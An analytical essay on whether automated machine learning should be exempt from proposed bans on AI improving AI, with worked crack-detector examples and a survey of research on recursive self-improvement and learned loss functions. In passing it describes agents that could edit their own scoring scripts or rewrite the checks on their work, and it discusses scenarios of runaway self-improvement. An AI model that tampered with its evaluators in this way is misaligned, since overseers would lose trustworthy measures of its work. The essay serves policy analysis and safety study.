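# Fixed, Human-Set Objectives as a Reason to Exempt Automated Machine Learning from Bans on Self-Improving AI

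## Automated machine learning and the argument for exempting it

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that searches over settings, architectures or training procedures for machine-learning models and keeps whichever scores best. It automates work that engineers otherwise do by hand, which is to build a model, measure how well it does, change something and build it again. Most people who use it want a better model for one particular task. Several proposals would forbid AI systems to improve AI systems, and read literally, that wording covers a program that tunes a neural network. One argument for exempting such programs, the fixed-objective argument, is that people choose the score the program tries to raise and the program cannot change it.

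### The search loop

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. An engineer supplies training data, which consists of examples with the right answers, and a training loss, a quantity that the weights should make small. Raymond (2025), in *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, describes the loss as a function that sums up everything a system gets right and wrong in a single number. A learning algorithm then goes through the examples many times, adjusting the weights slightly to lower that number.

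Someone has to make several choices before training starts. Raymond lists the learning algorithm, the loss function and the set of functions from which the algorithm may pick its model. Each choice builds in an assumption about the data. With squared error as the loss, for instance, one miss of ten units counts as much as a hundred misses of one unit; with absolute error, it counts as much as ten. Raymond cites the "no free lunch" theorems that Wolpert and Macready published in 1997, according to which no algorithm does better than another on average across all possible learning tasks. Sensible settings therefore depend on the task, and in practice people find them by trial and error.

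Hyperparameters are settings that engineers fix before training, such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) and the number of layers in a neural network. Training loss is not a fair way to compare these settings, because a model may achieve a low loss by memorising its examples. Engineers therefore hold back a second set of examples, the validation data, and compare finished models by a score computed on it, the validation metric. Most learning algorithms need a loss that changes smoothly with the weights to determine which way to adjust them. The metric does not have to be smooth, so it can differ from the loss and measure whatever people care about.

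In AutoML, a program called the searcher proposes settings to try. The software trains a candidate model with each one, scores the model on the validation data, and keeps it if it beats the best so far. The searcher then proposes another setting. Searchers differ in how they use the scores. Random search picks settings at random and uses the scores only to select the winner. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to estimate which untried setting is most promising. Evolutionary search makes small changes to high-scoring settings and drops low-scoring ones. In neural architecture search, the settings describe the network's layout, and the searcher may itself be a neural network that has learned to propose layouts that score well.

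The whole procedure fits in one formula with two levels:

$$\lambda^{*} = \arg\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} M\big(\theta^{*}(\lambda);\, D_{\text{val}}\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^{*}(\lambda) = \arg\min_{\theta} L\big(\theta;\, \lambda,\, D_{\text{train}}\big)$$

Here λ stands for the settings, Λ for the range of settings that people allow, θ for the weights, L for the training loss and M for the validation metric. The right-hand part of the formula is training, which finds the weights θ*(λ) with the lowest loss on the training data for given settings. The left-hand part is the search, which chooses the settings whose trained model scores highest on the validation data, or lowest if M measures an error. L is the inner objective, used to train each candidate, and M is the outer objective, used to select among candidates. The formula is slightly idealised, since real training stops short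 of the true minimum and a real search tries only some of the settings in Λ. The formula matters for the exemption because M stays fixed in it while the search varies λ and training varies θ.

Suppose a factory wants a classifier that detects cracks in photographs of machine parts. Its engineers have set aside 10,000 validation images, of which 100 show cracks. Plain accuracy would be a poor measure, because a model that labels every part sound would score 99%. The engineers instead choose balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of cracked parts that the model labels cracked and the share of sound parts that it labels sound. Suppose also that the searcher tries four values of a single setting, the weight that the training loss gives to cracked images. The results below are invented.

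| Weight on cracked images | Cracks caught (of 100) | Sound parts wrongly flagged (of 9,900) | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 99.00% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 60 | 99 | 98.61% | 79.5% |
| 30 | 80 | 198 | 97.82% | 89.0% |
| 100 | 95 | 990 | 90.05% | 92.5% |

The two metrics rank the candidates in opposite orders, so a search on balanced accuracy keeps the model that catches 95 cracks, while a search on plain accuracy keeps the model that finds none. Balanced accuracy counts each cracked image 99 times as heavily as each sound one. Whether that ratio is right depends on how much worse a missed crack is than a false alarm, and a factory that cannot recheck 990 good parts may want a different metric. The searcher does not make that judgement, and the same code can optimize either metric. However, the searcher did reweight the training loss in this example, which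 shows that a program can change the inner objective while the outer one stays as the engineers set it.

Even a sound metric somewhat overstates how good the winning model is. A model that would catch 80% of cracks in the long run will catch about 80 of these 100, give or take four, and a difference of four cracks changes balanced accuracy by two percentage points. A searcher that tries hundreds of roughly equal candidates will tend to keep one that scored well by chance. Engineers therefore usually hold back a further batch, the test data, which the searcher never uses. Raymond describes its purpose as an unbiased estimate of how the model performs on examples from outside its training.

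The searcher can also be a general-purpose AI agent. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let such an agent run for two days to find ways to train a language model faster. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened the training time. Karpathy then applied them to a larger, though still fairly small, language model and got an 11% speed-up. He named the system "autoresearch". Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, said that he had left it running overnight on a model trained on company data, and that it had delivered a 19% performance gain after 37 experiments. Both men were describing their own results, on small models. According to Fortune, the system drew attention because it came close to the old idea of AI that improves itself, but it follows the familiar loop of proposing a change, training the model, scoring the result and keeping what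 works.

### Why people want an exemption

The clearest occasion for an exemption is *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024), a plan for averting human extinction by AI that staff at the campaign group ControlAI published in October 2024. It proposes new laws and institutions to prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence for the next 20 years. Its safety conditions include "No AIs improving AIs", as well as requirements that no AI should be able to break out of its environment and that AI systems should not reach superhuman level at general tasks.

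Miotti and colleagues included that last condition to keep the feedback loops in which AIs improve AIs slow, supervisable and understandable, and so prevent an unforeseen explosion in capability. They also wanted to stop a determined actor from using AI to break through the other limits. The rule would deny any AI "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". It would still allow an AI to write trivial functions or correct a programmer's typos, but would prohibit a language model from training itself by optimising its own parameters.

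One critic, writing the same week, thought this line between major and minor roles would be either too restrictive to implement or too weak to be useful. For example, writing a function that launches a hyperparameter search seemed to the critic a trivial task that the condition should allow, but the wording did not settle whether it did. The same doubt applied to all code that a programmer produces faster with an AI assistant. The critic also expected AI laboratories to fight the rule hard because it would interfere with their basic work.

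The example combines two ways AutoML can run into such a ban. An AI assistant may write the search script, or someone may consider the running script itself an AI that improves AIs. The fixed-objective argument works far better for the running script. An assistant that writes the script from scratch may well write the scoring function too, and then it is doubtful that people chose the metric in any serious sense.

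One of the plan's authors answered that the enforcing policy was narrower than the critic feared. It would cover only "found systems", meaning AI systems produced by mathematical optimisation, and not AIs or other code that humans write. The author said that this made the policy much less burdensome and left most innocuous software untouched. Another reader replied that the definition would still cover nearly every useful AI system of the day, including ChatGPT, because gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, finds their weights.

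Restricting the law to found systems would exempt some AutoML but not all of it. On the natural reading, the restriction concerns the program that does the improving. Random search is a few lines of human code, so it is exempt. Bayesian optimisation is harder to classify, because human code fits a statistical model to past scores and the fitted model then steers the search. A neural network that proposes architectures is plainly a found system, and so is the language model behind an agent like Karpathy's. The factory could therefore run the same search, over the same settings, on the same 10,000 images, and be covered by the law or not, depending on what steers the search. Anyone who regards all these versions as equally harmless needs a ground for exemption other than the searcher's origin. Other proposals face a similar problem. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025)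 attributes to international scientists a red line against AI improving AI without explicit human approval and assistance. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, would have someone specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks.

### The argument, premise by premise

Instead of asking where the searcher came from, the fixed-objective argument looks at what the searcher may alter. It runs as follows.

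1. People choose the metric before the search begins.
2. The searcher cannot change the metric.
3. What makes AI that improves AI dangerous is the power to redefine what counts as improvement.
4. So search of this kind belongs outside a ban on AI improving AI.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Writers on self-improving AI have made points similar to parts of it, but those whose views are closest to it make somewhat different distinctions.

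The conclusion follows only if premise 3 means that AI improving AI poses no special danger once someone else controls the definition of improvement. If the power to redefine improvement is merely one danger among several, a searcher without that power may be dangerous in some other way, and a ban might have good reason to cover it. Premises 1 and 2 describe a particular set-up, so an inspector could find them true of the factory's search and false of another company's, and only the second search would lose its exemption. Premise 3 is a claim about where the danger comes from, which nobody can check by inspecting a search. If it is wrong, no search qualifies for exemption on this ground, however carefully its owners protect the metric.

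Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, also put ordinary tuning on one side of a line and something more worrying on the other. They write the difference as two update rules:

$$D_{t+1} = D_t,\quad x_{t+1} = \Omega(x_t; D_t) \qquad \text{against} \qquad S_{t+1} = \Psi(S_t, R_t, C_t)$$

In ordinary optimisation, the design space D, the menu of possible designs, stays the same from one round t to the next, and a fixed procedure Ω changes only the current choice x within it. In what Li and colleagues call recursive self-design, the system S that does the searching changes in response to feedback R, under constraints C such as sandboxing and human oversight. In their view, an AI that adjusts how many times it retries a task gives weak evidence of recursive self-design. An AI that invents a new way of editing files gives stronger evidence, because it has changed how it will approach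 later tasks.

Li and colleagues' distinction would also class the factory's search as harmless, but for a different reason. They look at whether the menu of options is fixed, while the fixed-objective argument looks at whether the score is, and the two tests can give different results. Their definition of recursive self-design requires an external task or utility function to decide which descendants survive, so a score set from outside can hardly rule it out. Their main case, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, worked towards benchmarks that people had picked. A legislator who used their distinction to exempt AutoML would create an exemption for fixed menus rather than for fixed scores.

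An earlier, related argument, in a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, puts more weight on measurement. The report compares a potential path to unsafe AI agents with a potential path to low-risk AI tools. On the unsafe path, "open-ended, unguided" recursive improvement produces a superintelligent system that acquires broad knowledge of the world and develops explicit long-range goals. On the low-risk path, the improvement is still recursive, but it is measured and repeatable, and it produces learners with minimal content that others can tutor in a speciality and assign to given problems. This resembles premise 3 but supports it less than it seems to, because the paths differ in more than measurement. The low-risk systems also know little and work only on problems they are given, so the comparison doesn't show whether measurement alone would be enough.

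The usual story about self-improving AI does not require the AI to redefine what counts as improvement. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, summarises the story before disputing it. An AI that gains the ability to improve itself does so, because greater capability helps with almost any goal. The improved version can improve itself further, and so on until the resulting systems are superintelligent and beyond control. If their goals do not include human flourishing, they do serious harm in pursuing them. Such an AI could keep the same goals, and the same idea of what a better AI would be, throughout. On this account the danger comes from growing capability combined with bad goals. Salib doubts that AIs would choose to improve themselves, but this does not support premise 3, because his doubt is about the AI's motive, and the story never required a change of metric.

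Premise 3 still has some merit. If the factory's searcher could rewrite its own score, it might drift to a metric that was easier to satisfy, and the engineers would no longer know whether a rising number meant better crack detection. With a fixed metric, every candidate is tested on the same 10,000 images, so people can compare candidates and stop the search if something looks wrong. That serves one of the aims behind *A Narrow Path*, which is to have feedback loops that people can supervise and understand. It does much less to keep those loops slow. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days, and a fixed metric may even speed up a search, because it is quick to compute and needs no further human thought.

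A defender could reply that the factory's searcher has none of the other features that make self-improving AI frightening. It has no goals beyond the score, and its gains never feed back into the search, because a better crack detector is no better at designing crack detectors. The reply seems right about the factory, but it works because crack detection is a narrow task, and it would work just as well if the searcher had invented the metric. It is weakest for a case like autoresearch, where an AI agent looks for faster ways to train language models, the kind of system such agents run on. Even if a person set that metric and guarded it perfectly, the gains might still flow back to the searcher.

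Premises 1 and 2 seem to hold in the factory example. The engineers specified balanced accuracy as the metric, people labelled the images, and a random-search script contains no instruction that could change the metric or the labels. Both premises need more care when the searcher is an agent that proposes candidates by editing code. The scoring function is also code, perhaps in a file on the same machine. In that case, "cannot change the metric" may mean that the agent has no permission to edit the file, or only that nobody has told it to edit the file.

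## What makes an objective fixed and externally set

An exemption would have to define "objective" more precisely than the engineers in the factory example, who would say that their search has one objective, to find a good crack detector. At least five things in that search are called "objective", and the searcher may change one of them while people keep control of the rest.

### Five things people call the objective

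Two of the five are the training loss, which the searcher may reweight under the fixed-objective argument, and the validation metric, which here is balanced accuracy. A metric is a formula, so someone must supply data to compute a score, in this case the 10,000 labelled images.

New data can change which model wins even if the formula stays the same. Suppose inspectors discover that 20 of the 100 images labelled "cracked" show only harmless scratches, and that the model with a weight of 30 had missed exactly those 20. With corrected labels, that model's balanced accuracy rises from 89.0% to 99.0%. The model with a weight of 100, which had won with 92.5%, now scores at most 94.9%.

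A rule for keeping or stopping turns scores into decisions. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, treats this rule separately from the checker that judges individual tasks and from the result people want in real use. Lu gives a cautious rule for replacing an old version of a system with a new one. People run both on m fresh tasks, take the difference in score on each task (a number between −1 and 1), and accept the new version only if the average difference exceeds

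$$\tau + b + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

Here τ is the gain that people require, b is an allowance for the difference between the tests and real use, and δ is the risk they will tolerate of accepting a version that falls short. With 16 tasks, each a clear win for one version or the other, τ and b at zero, and δ at 5%, the threshold is 0.61, so the new version must win at least 13 tasks. A worthless change would pass this test about 1% of the time, compared with about 40% under the usual rule of keeping whichever version wins more tasks.

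Finally, the metric stands for a human purpose. The factory wants few cracked parts to reach its customers, without too much rechecking. In Lu's formula, b accounts for the gap between score and purpose, and no one can tell from the test scores how large b should be. In one of Lu's examples, the score shows a gain of 1 on every task while the true effect is a loss of 1, so more testing only strengthens the wrong conclusion.

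The purpose can also change while everything else stays the same. If the factory switches to an alloy that fails through pores instead of cracks, the search will keep finding better crack detectors. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call this failure "frame lock-in" in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. They argue that a closed loop can't detect it, because doing so requires a vantage point outside the loop's own criteria.

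Confusing these senses could produce a strange law. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, tabulate whether each kind of self-improvement can change a system's parameters, training data, objective, architecture or overall code. They mark the objective as fixed for self-play and changeable for a category that includes both neural architecture search and AI agents that do research. A ban that exempted only the methods with a fixed objective in this table would allow self-play and prohibit architecture search. Weston and Foerster probably mean the training objective, since an ordinary architecture search ranks its candidates on a metric that people chose.

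### Four questions about the criterion

The fixed-objective argument is about the criterion that decides which candidate survives. Here, "criterion" covers the metric, the data behind it, and the rule for keeping candidates or stopping the search. Four questions help establish whether a criterion is fixed and externally set.

*Authorship.* The argument's premise that people choose the metric requires that people wrote the criterion. Authorship may differ from part to part, as when a person writes the formula and a program generates the test cases. People can write the criterion without staying involved afterwards. Lu considers a system that cannot tell from its observations which of two incompatible goals a person has. If that person is the only source of the information, the system must get it from them or decline to answer, but they only need to tell it once.

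A fixed objective uses the same criterion for the whole search. One way to test this is to score the same candidate on the first day and again on the last. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, something in the criterion has changed, even if the scoring file has not.

One question is whether the searcher can alter the metric, its code or its data. It may be unable to, or it may be able to but instructed not to.

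An objective is grounded if its verdicts rest on something the system does not produce, such as human labels, physical measurements or the rules of a game. The argument's premises do not mention grounding, and a criterion can satisfy them without it. People could write down the rule "keep the model that is most confident in its answers", leave it unchanged for the whole search and store it where the searcher cannot reach it. The verdicts would still come entirely from the candidates' confidence in their own answers.

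Chen and colleagues give some reason to care about grounding. They rank feedback signals, with proof checkers at the top, followed by tests and benchmarks, then trained judges, and finally a model's own confidence or consistency. They report that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the signal ranks higher, though they describe this as a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. They also cite an experiment in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and a single outside check at the third round got the process moving again.

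### Hard cases

The table applies the questions to six arrangements. Several answers are arguable.

| Case | Authorship | Timing | Access | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search scored on labelled images | People | Same throughout | None | Human labels |
| Several metrics, with a person picking from the results | People | Metrics fixed, trade-off settled afterwards | None | Human labels |
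| A team that changes the metric between runs | People | Fixed within a run only | None | Human labels |
| Self-play | People wrote the rules | Rules fixed, opponent changes | Searcher supplies the opponent | Rules of the game |
| A fixed prompt to a model judge | People wrote the prompt, training shaped the standard | Fixed if the judge's weights are | None to prompt or weights | Weak without an anchor |
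| Scoring code in the searcher's workspace | People | Depends on the searcher | Yes | Human labels, until the searcher changes them |

Grid search tries every combination of settings on a list that someone wrote in advance. If it ranks candidates by balanced accuracy, its objective is fixed and externally set. This is no longer true if an engineer ranks them by training loss and the settings include the loss's weight on cracked images. With that weight at zero, a model that calls every part sound has zero loss, so the search would choose it. The search has edited no code, but one of its settings changes the criterion. The two-level formula for AutoML excludes this, because there the settings affect the score only through the trained model's parameters.

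In the next case, the engineers record cracks caught and good parts wrongly flagged as separate metrics and ask for every candidate that no other candidate beats on both. All four of the factory's candidates qualify, because each one that catches more cracks also flags more good parts. If the manager then picks the model with a weight of 30, she has implicitly decided that catching one more crack is worth at least 5 false alarms but no more than about 53. Nobody wrote that ratio down before the search began, so on a strict reading the premise that people choose the metric beforehand is false here, although a person has more control over the outcome than in the original search.

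A team that changes its metric between runs meets the timing requirement if an inspector looks at one run, but fails it if the inspector looks at the whole project. The change may be right, for example after the switch to the new alloy, but it means that scores from different runs can no longer be compared. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, suggest rescoring the same candidates under the different versions of an evaluator to separate changes in the standard from changes in the candidates. If the team asks an AI assistant for a new metric and adopts its suggestion unread, it may also be unclear whether a human set the metric.

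In self-play, a system trains against copies of itself. In a board game, people wrote the rule for winning and the program cannot change it, but a 55% win rate against last week's version means something different from 55% against this week's. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that always plays paper beats one that always plays rock. Its successor always plays scissors and beats it, and the next successor always plays rock and beats that. Every version has a perfect record against the one before, but after three rounds of improvement the search has returned to always playing rock. The rules decided every game, but the search supplied the opponents, which are half of the data behind the score. Testing each version against a frozen set of opponents would restore a stable criterion.

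Some self-play systems also write their own problems. Chen and colleagues report that this works very well where a program can verify the answers, as in theorem proving. They also cite a study that found that the system collapses by default if it lacks either control over what enters its training data or a reward anchored in reality.

A person may prompt a model judge to "rate this summary from 1 to 10 for accuracy" and never change the prompt. But the judge's training determined what earns an 8, so the person set much less of the standard than the engineers did when they chose balanced accuracy. Whether the standard stays fixed also depends on the judge's weights, because a provider may replace the model behind an unchanged name. Freezing both the prompt and the weights stops the standard from drifting, but Gong and colleagues point out that a fixed evaluator can still distort selection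 if it is biased, and researchers have documented several biases in model judges.

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same answer, so the rule for deciding which answers to keep matters. Lu gives the example of a checker that wrongly accepts a bad answer a quarter of the time. Accepting the answer if any of three independent calls approves it raises the error rate to 58%, while requiring a majority lowers it to 16%. Repeating the call does not help if the judge makes the same mistake every time.

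The final case is an agent that edits code in a folder that also contains the scoring script. An instruction to leave the script alone works only if the agent obeys it. Comparing the script before and after the run shows whether the agent disobeyed, but only after the fact. Making the file read-only removes one way of disobeying. Running the scorer on another machine, which receives a finished model and returns a number, removes more, though the agent may still influence whatever else that machine reads.

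Lu tested an enforced limit on small programs built from three logical operators. The surrounding software rejected any edit outside the positions that the search had permission to change. The search could reach 9 distinct programs with two positions open and 27 with all three open. Feedback on failed attempts cut the average number of checks from 14 to about 4 in the larger set, but no search strategy could reach a tenth program while only two positions were open. An instruction to leave the other positions unchanged would not guarantee this against a more capable searcher. However, Lu's setting is far simpler than a real coding agent with a command line, and Lu notes that the hidden target program was private to the software interface but not cryptographically isolated.

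Perfectly protecting a test doesn't always stop a searcher from passing it by trial and error. Lu imagines a secret test, drawn at random from N possible tests, and N candidates that each pass a different one. Any given candidate has a 1-in-N chance of passing, but a searcher that submits all of them is certain to get one through. The searcher never sees or alters the test, and learns only whether each candidate passed.

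### How researchers mark what a system may change

Of the several published ways to sort self-improving systems by what stays fixed, Chen and colleagues' comes closest to the fixed-objective argument. In what they call bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, it also modifies "the criteria or machinery of improvement itself", with no fixed external anchor. They place nearly all of the 1,250 papers they classified on the bounded side. That count is rough because they sorted the papers by applying keyword rules to titles and abstracts, as *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) also notes. It also leaves out whatever the leading AI companies do not publish.

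The phrase "criteria or machinery" combines two things that can come apart, as Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, make clear. They divide a system into a policy h, which carries out tasks, an inductive bias B, which covers the choices that govern how the policy learns, and an update function U, which revises those choices:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathcal{A}_{B_t}(h_t, E_{t+1}), \qquad (B_{t+1}, U_{t+1}) = U_t(B_t, h_{t+1}, F_{t+1})$$

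E is new experience, F is feedback, and 𝒜 is the learning process. AutoML revises B automatically, but Pu and colleagues do not count it as recursive self-improvement because it keeps the same search rule U. Their reason does not depend on who sets the metric. They even allow B to include the training objective and the criteria for evaluating models.

Their example is a coding agent that submits untested patches. In one version, the agent adds an instruction to run tests before submitting, which changes h. In another, it changes the rule for selecting its training examples, which changes B. In the recursive version, it replaces the procedure that revises this rule, which changes U. The task objective and the externally specified acceptance criteria stay fixed in every version. A system can therefore be recursive by this definition and still satisfy the conditions on authorship, timing and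 access.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes a fixed evaluation part of the test for recursive self-improvement. Each generation must be better than the one that produced it at making further improvements, as measured by a single outer evaluation that never changes. If the evaluation changed too, nobody could tell whether the process was speeding up. The requirement is awkward for the fixed-objective argument, which treats a fixed evaluation as a sign that the dangerous kind of self-improvement is absent.

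The same paper observes that an unchanging program, an interpreter, can run an improvement procedure whose code keeps changing. A company could use this to claim that its search rule never changes, because the interpreter never does. It could make the same claim about a metric, since a program that always runs whatever is in the scoring file is trivially a fixed evaluator. Scoring the same candidate at the start and at the end avoids this problem, because it compares the scores themselves, however the software is described.

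Labels can mislead in other ways. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of work on robots, distinguishes the learner from the process that improves it by how the system uses each component. A coding agent's skill at writing tests belongs to the learner when the agent checks its own patch before submitting it, but becomes part of the criterion when those tests decide which version of the agent is kept. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes a self-improving system as frozen model weights together with editable code, which includes prompts, tools and verifiers. It warns that frozen weights are not sufficient evidence that the range of changes the system can make is fixed. A company could truthfully tell an inspector that its model never changes even though the agent rewrites the checks on its own work.

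More general formalisms give the evaluator no special status. Gong and colleagues write the evaluator as J with a time index t, as they do for the updater that proposes changes, and they say that any modification of either must be tracked as part of the evolving system. The fixed-objective argument covers the special case in which J stays the same in every round. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) lists evaluators with solvers, stored data, trainers, interpreters and improvers as parts of a single mutable state, so someone has to protect an evaluator if it is to stay fixed.

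Lu's theory paper gives an example of such protection. A learner tries to identify a hidden yes-or-no rule by asking a teacher for answers, and the program that chooses the questions may rewrite itself. A protected check allows a question only if its answer will add information, and otherwise replaces it with one from a list supplied in advance. The learner then never needs more than a known number of questions, whatever the rewritten program does. This guarantee applies only if nothing can alter the check.

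*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) classifies systems by which part can change and what the system verifies its changes against. It describes AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-writing agent, as evolving programs against a fixed evaluator, and it finds that the procedure making the improvements is almost always a fixed program too. An exemption could use this kind of classification because it lists the evaluator separately.

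### The objection that every system is a closed loop

A sceptic could reply that no criterion is truly independent of the searcher. In control theory, an open-loop system's inputs do not depend on its outputs, while a closed-loop system's inputs do. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an online essay, proposes limits on closed-loop AI, especially a moratorium on AIs that improve themselves or train other AIs. The essay's guess is that this might make people 20% safer, but it also lists reasons why the line is hard to draw. No real system is wholly open-loop, because the physical world connects its outputs to its inputs. Two open-loop systems can form a closed loop together. A system may also look open at one level of description and closed at another. For example, a language model's weights may never change, but it may store notes that affect its later behaviour.

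A reader of the essay suggested a narrower definition, under which a loop is closed only if the output is evaluated against some objective and the result is fed back as input. Bayesian optimisation is a closed loop by this definition, but random search is not, because its scores never affect what it tries next. Another reader pointed out that factories have run closed-loop control systems with neural networks since the mid-1990s. Both points are compatible with the fixed-objective argument, under which scores can steer the searcher's proposals but its results cannot affect the criterion.

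Search results can still change the metric through people, though. The engineers look at the winning crack detector, notice that it flags shiny parts, and add shiny parts to the validation images. After a year of this, the metric depends heavily on what earlier searches produced. A defender would answer that an exemption can name a particular program and run, and that within those limits the results don't change the metric. The essay concedes this when it says that people can build systems that are open-loop in effect. This answer seems good enough for a single run.

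The argument for exemption is less convincing when two searches depend on each other. Suppose one program searches for better language models and scores them with a model judge, while another searches for better judges and scores them by their agreement with a set of ratings. Each has a fixed criterion that it cannot alter, so each would pass an inspection on its own. But the first program's criterion changes whenever the second finds a better judge. The pair's objective is still externally set if people supplied the ratings, but not if the ratings come from language models that the first program produced.

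## Learned loss functions

A searcher is more likely to change the training loss than any other objective. In the factory example, it adjusted one number in that loss, the weight on cracked images. From about 2019, researchers began to let a search produce the whole loss, as a formula or a small neural network. A learned loss function is a training loss whose form or parameters come from search rather than from a person.

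The loss used to train a model often disagrees with the metric used to judge it. A tiny change to a crack detector's weights usually leaves all its classifications the same, so accuracy stays flat and doesn't show the learning algorithm which way to adjust the weights. Engineers therefore train on a smooth substitute, usually cross-entropy, which penalises a model more the less probability it gave to the right answer. *AutoLoss-Zero* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard losses as approximations to particular metrics and argues that the mismatch makes models worse. People have designed closer substitutes by hand, but each one takes expertise and suits only its own metric.

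### The two-level formula with a searched loss

Only one symbol has to be added to the formula for automated machine learning:

$$(\lambda^{*}, \varphi^{*}) = \arg\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda,\ \varphi \in \Phi} M\big(\theta^{*}(\lambda,\varphi);\, D_{\text{val}}\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^{*}(\lambda,\varphi) = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\varphi}\big(\theta;\, \lambda,\, D_{\text{train}}\big)$$

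Here φ describes the loss, which can be a single number, a formula, or the weights of a small neural network, and Φ is the set of losses that people allow. The metric M does not contain φ, so choosing a loss that is easy to minimise does not by itself improve the score.

In the factory, φ can be the weight on cracked images in an otherwise ordinary cross-entropy:

$$L_{\varphi} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[\varphi\, y_j \log p_j + (1-y_j)\log(1-p_j)\Big]$$

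N is the number of training images, y is 1 for a cracked part and 0 for a sound one, and p is the model's estimated probability of a crack. The model labels a part cracked if p is above one half. Take a group of photographs that the model cannot tell apart, and let q be the share of them that show cracks. The loss is lowest when the model gives the whole group the probability φq/(φq + 1 − q). If q is 10%, this probability is 10% when φ is 1, so the model passes the whole group as sound. When φ is 20, the probability is 69%, so the model flags them all. A weight of 20 in effect makes the model flag any group in which more than one part in 21 is cracked.

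Suppose the factory has bought a better camera, so its earlier search results no longer apply. The searcher tries these two weights on the usual 10,000 validation images. The new results are also invented.

| Weight on cracked images | Cracks missed (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 99.4% | 79.9% |
| 20 | 10 | 300 | 96.9% | 93.5% |

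A search on plain accuracy selects the first loss, while a search on balanced accuracy selects the second. The second loss catches 30 more cracks but raises 280 more false alarms, so its heavier weight is right for a factory where a missed crack does more harm than about nine false alarms. Comparing the training losses could not have settled the choice, because a cracked part that the model gives a 20% chance of being cracked adds 1.6 under the first loss and 32 under the second.

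### Searching over formulas

A search can also build the formula itself. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2019), in *Improved Training Speed, Accuracy, and Data Utilization Through Loss Function Optimization*, did this with genetic programming, which represents each formula as a tree and makes new trees from good ones. Their software started with 80 random trees made from the true label, the prediction, the numbers 1 and −1, the four arithmetic operations, logarithms, squares and square roots. It trained a small network with each formula for 2,000 steps on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and scored the formula by the network's performance on validation images. It then swapped branches between formulas, favouring high scorers, made a few random changes, and kept the six best formulas unchanged. Once this search had found a good formula, a second search tuned its numerical coefficients.

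The best-known result is a loss that they named Baikal, because its graph resembles the bed of the lake:

$$L_{\text{Baikal}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log p_i - \frac{y_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Here n is the number of classes, p is the probability the model gives to each class, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Averaged over ten networks each, test accuracy was 98.99% with cross-entropy, 99.33% with Baikal and 99.47% with the tuned version. On 10,000 test images, that is about 101 errors with cross-entropy and 53 with the tuned version. Baikal also beat cross-entropy at every length of training tested on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs.

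Baikal penalises a model for being too confident in the right answer, which hardly anyone would have designed on purpose. With two classes, and probability p on the correct one, the loss is proportional to −log p + 1/p − log(1 − p). Setting its slope to zero gives p² = ½, so the loss is lowest when the model is about 71% sure of the right answer. A model that is 99% sure, and right, has a loss of 2.81, compared with 1.69 for a model that gives each class 50%. With ten classes, as in MNIST, the same calculation puts the minimum at about 32%. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen think this explains why Baikal works, since a model that cannot become too confident is less likely to memorise its training examples. Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability, so this property did not count against Baikal in their search.

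Small differences in how people define the score can lead to very different losses. Akhmedova and Körber (2024), in *Next Generation Loss Function for Image Classification*, ran five genetic searches for a loss that works well in general, changing only how they scored candidates. Some searches trained a network from scratch and others adjusted one already trained on other images. Some used one dataset and another used three, and one counted wins over cross-entropy instead of raw error. They tested the five winners on seven datasets. One beat cross-entropy by 2.11% on average, while another did 27.21% worse, with a drop of 62.45% on a set of tissue images.

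AutoLoss-Zero applies evolutionary search to harder vision tasks, including object detection. Li, Fu and colleagues gave it 14 basic operations and 20 random formulas to start from. In each round the software draws 5% of the current formulas at random, picks the best scorer among them and usually changes it, either by inserting, deleting or replacing operations or by substituting a new random formula. Most random formulas produce networks that do no better than guessing, so the software checks each formula before training a network with it. It takes an untrained network's predictions on five examples, adjusts those predictions directly to lower the candidate loss, and rejects the formula unless the task's evaluation metric rises enough. One graphics chip can check 500 to 1,000 formulas a minute. In a test on object detection, this check and two other shortcuts let the search cover more than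 a million formulas in 48 hours, compared with about 300 without them.

The gains varied by task. For semantic segmentation, which means assigning every pixel of a photograph to a category, the best formula scored 80.7 on the usual measure of overlap with the true regions, against 78.7 for cross-entropy. For object detection, the search reached 38.1, against 37.3 for the standard losses and 38.5 for an earlier search designed specifically for detection. From a random start, the search found ordinary cross-entropy, −y log p, as one of the four formulas in its detection loss.

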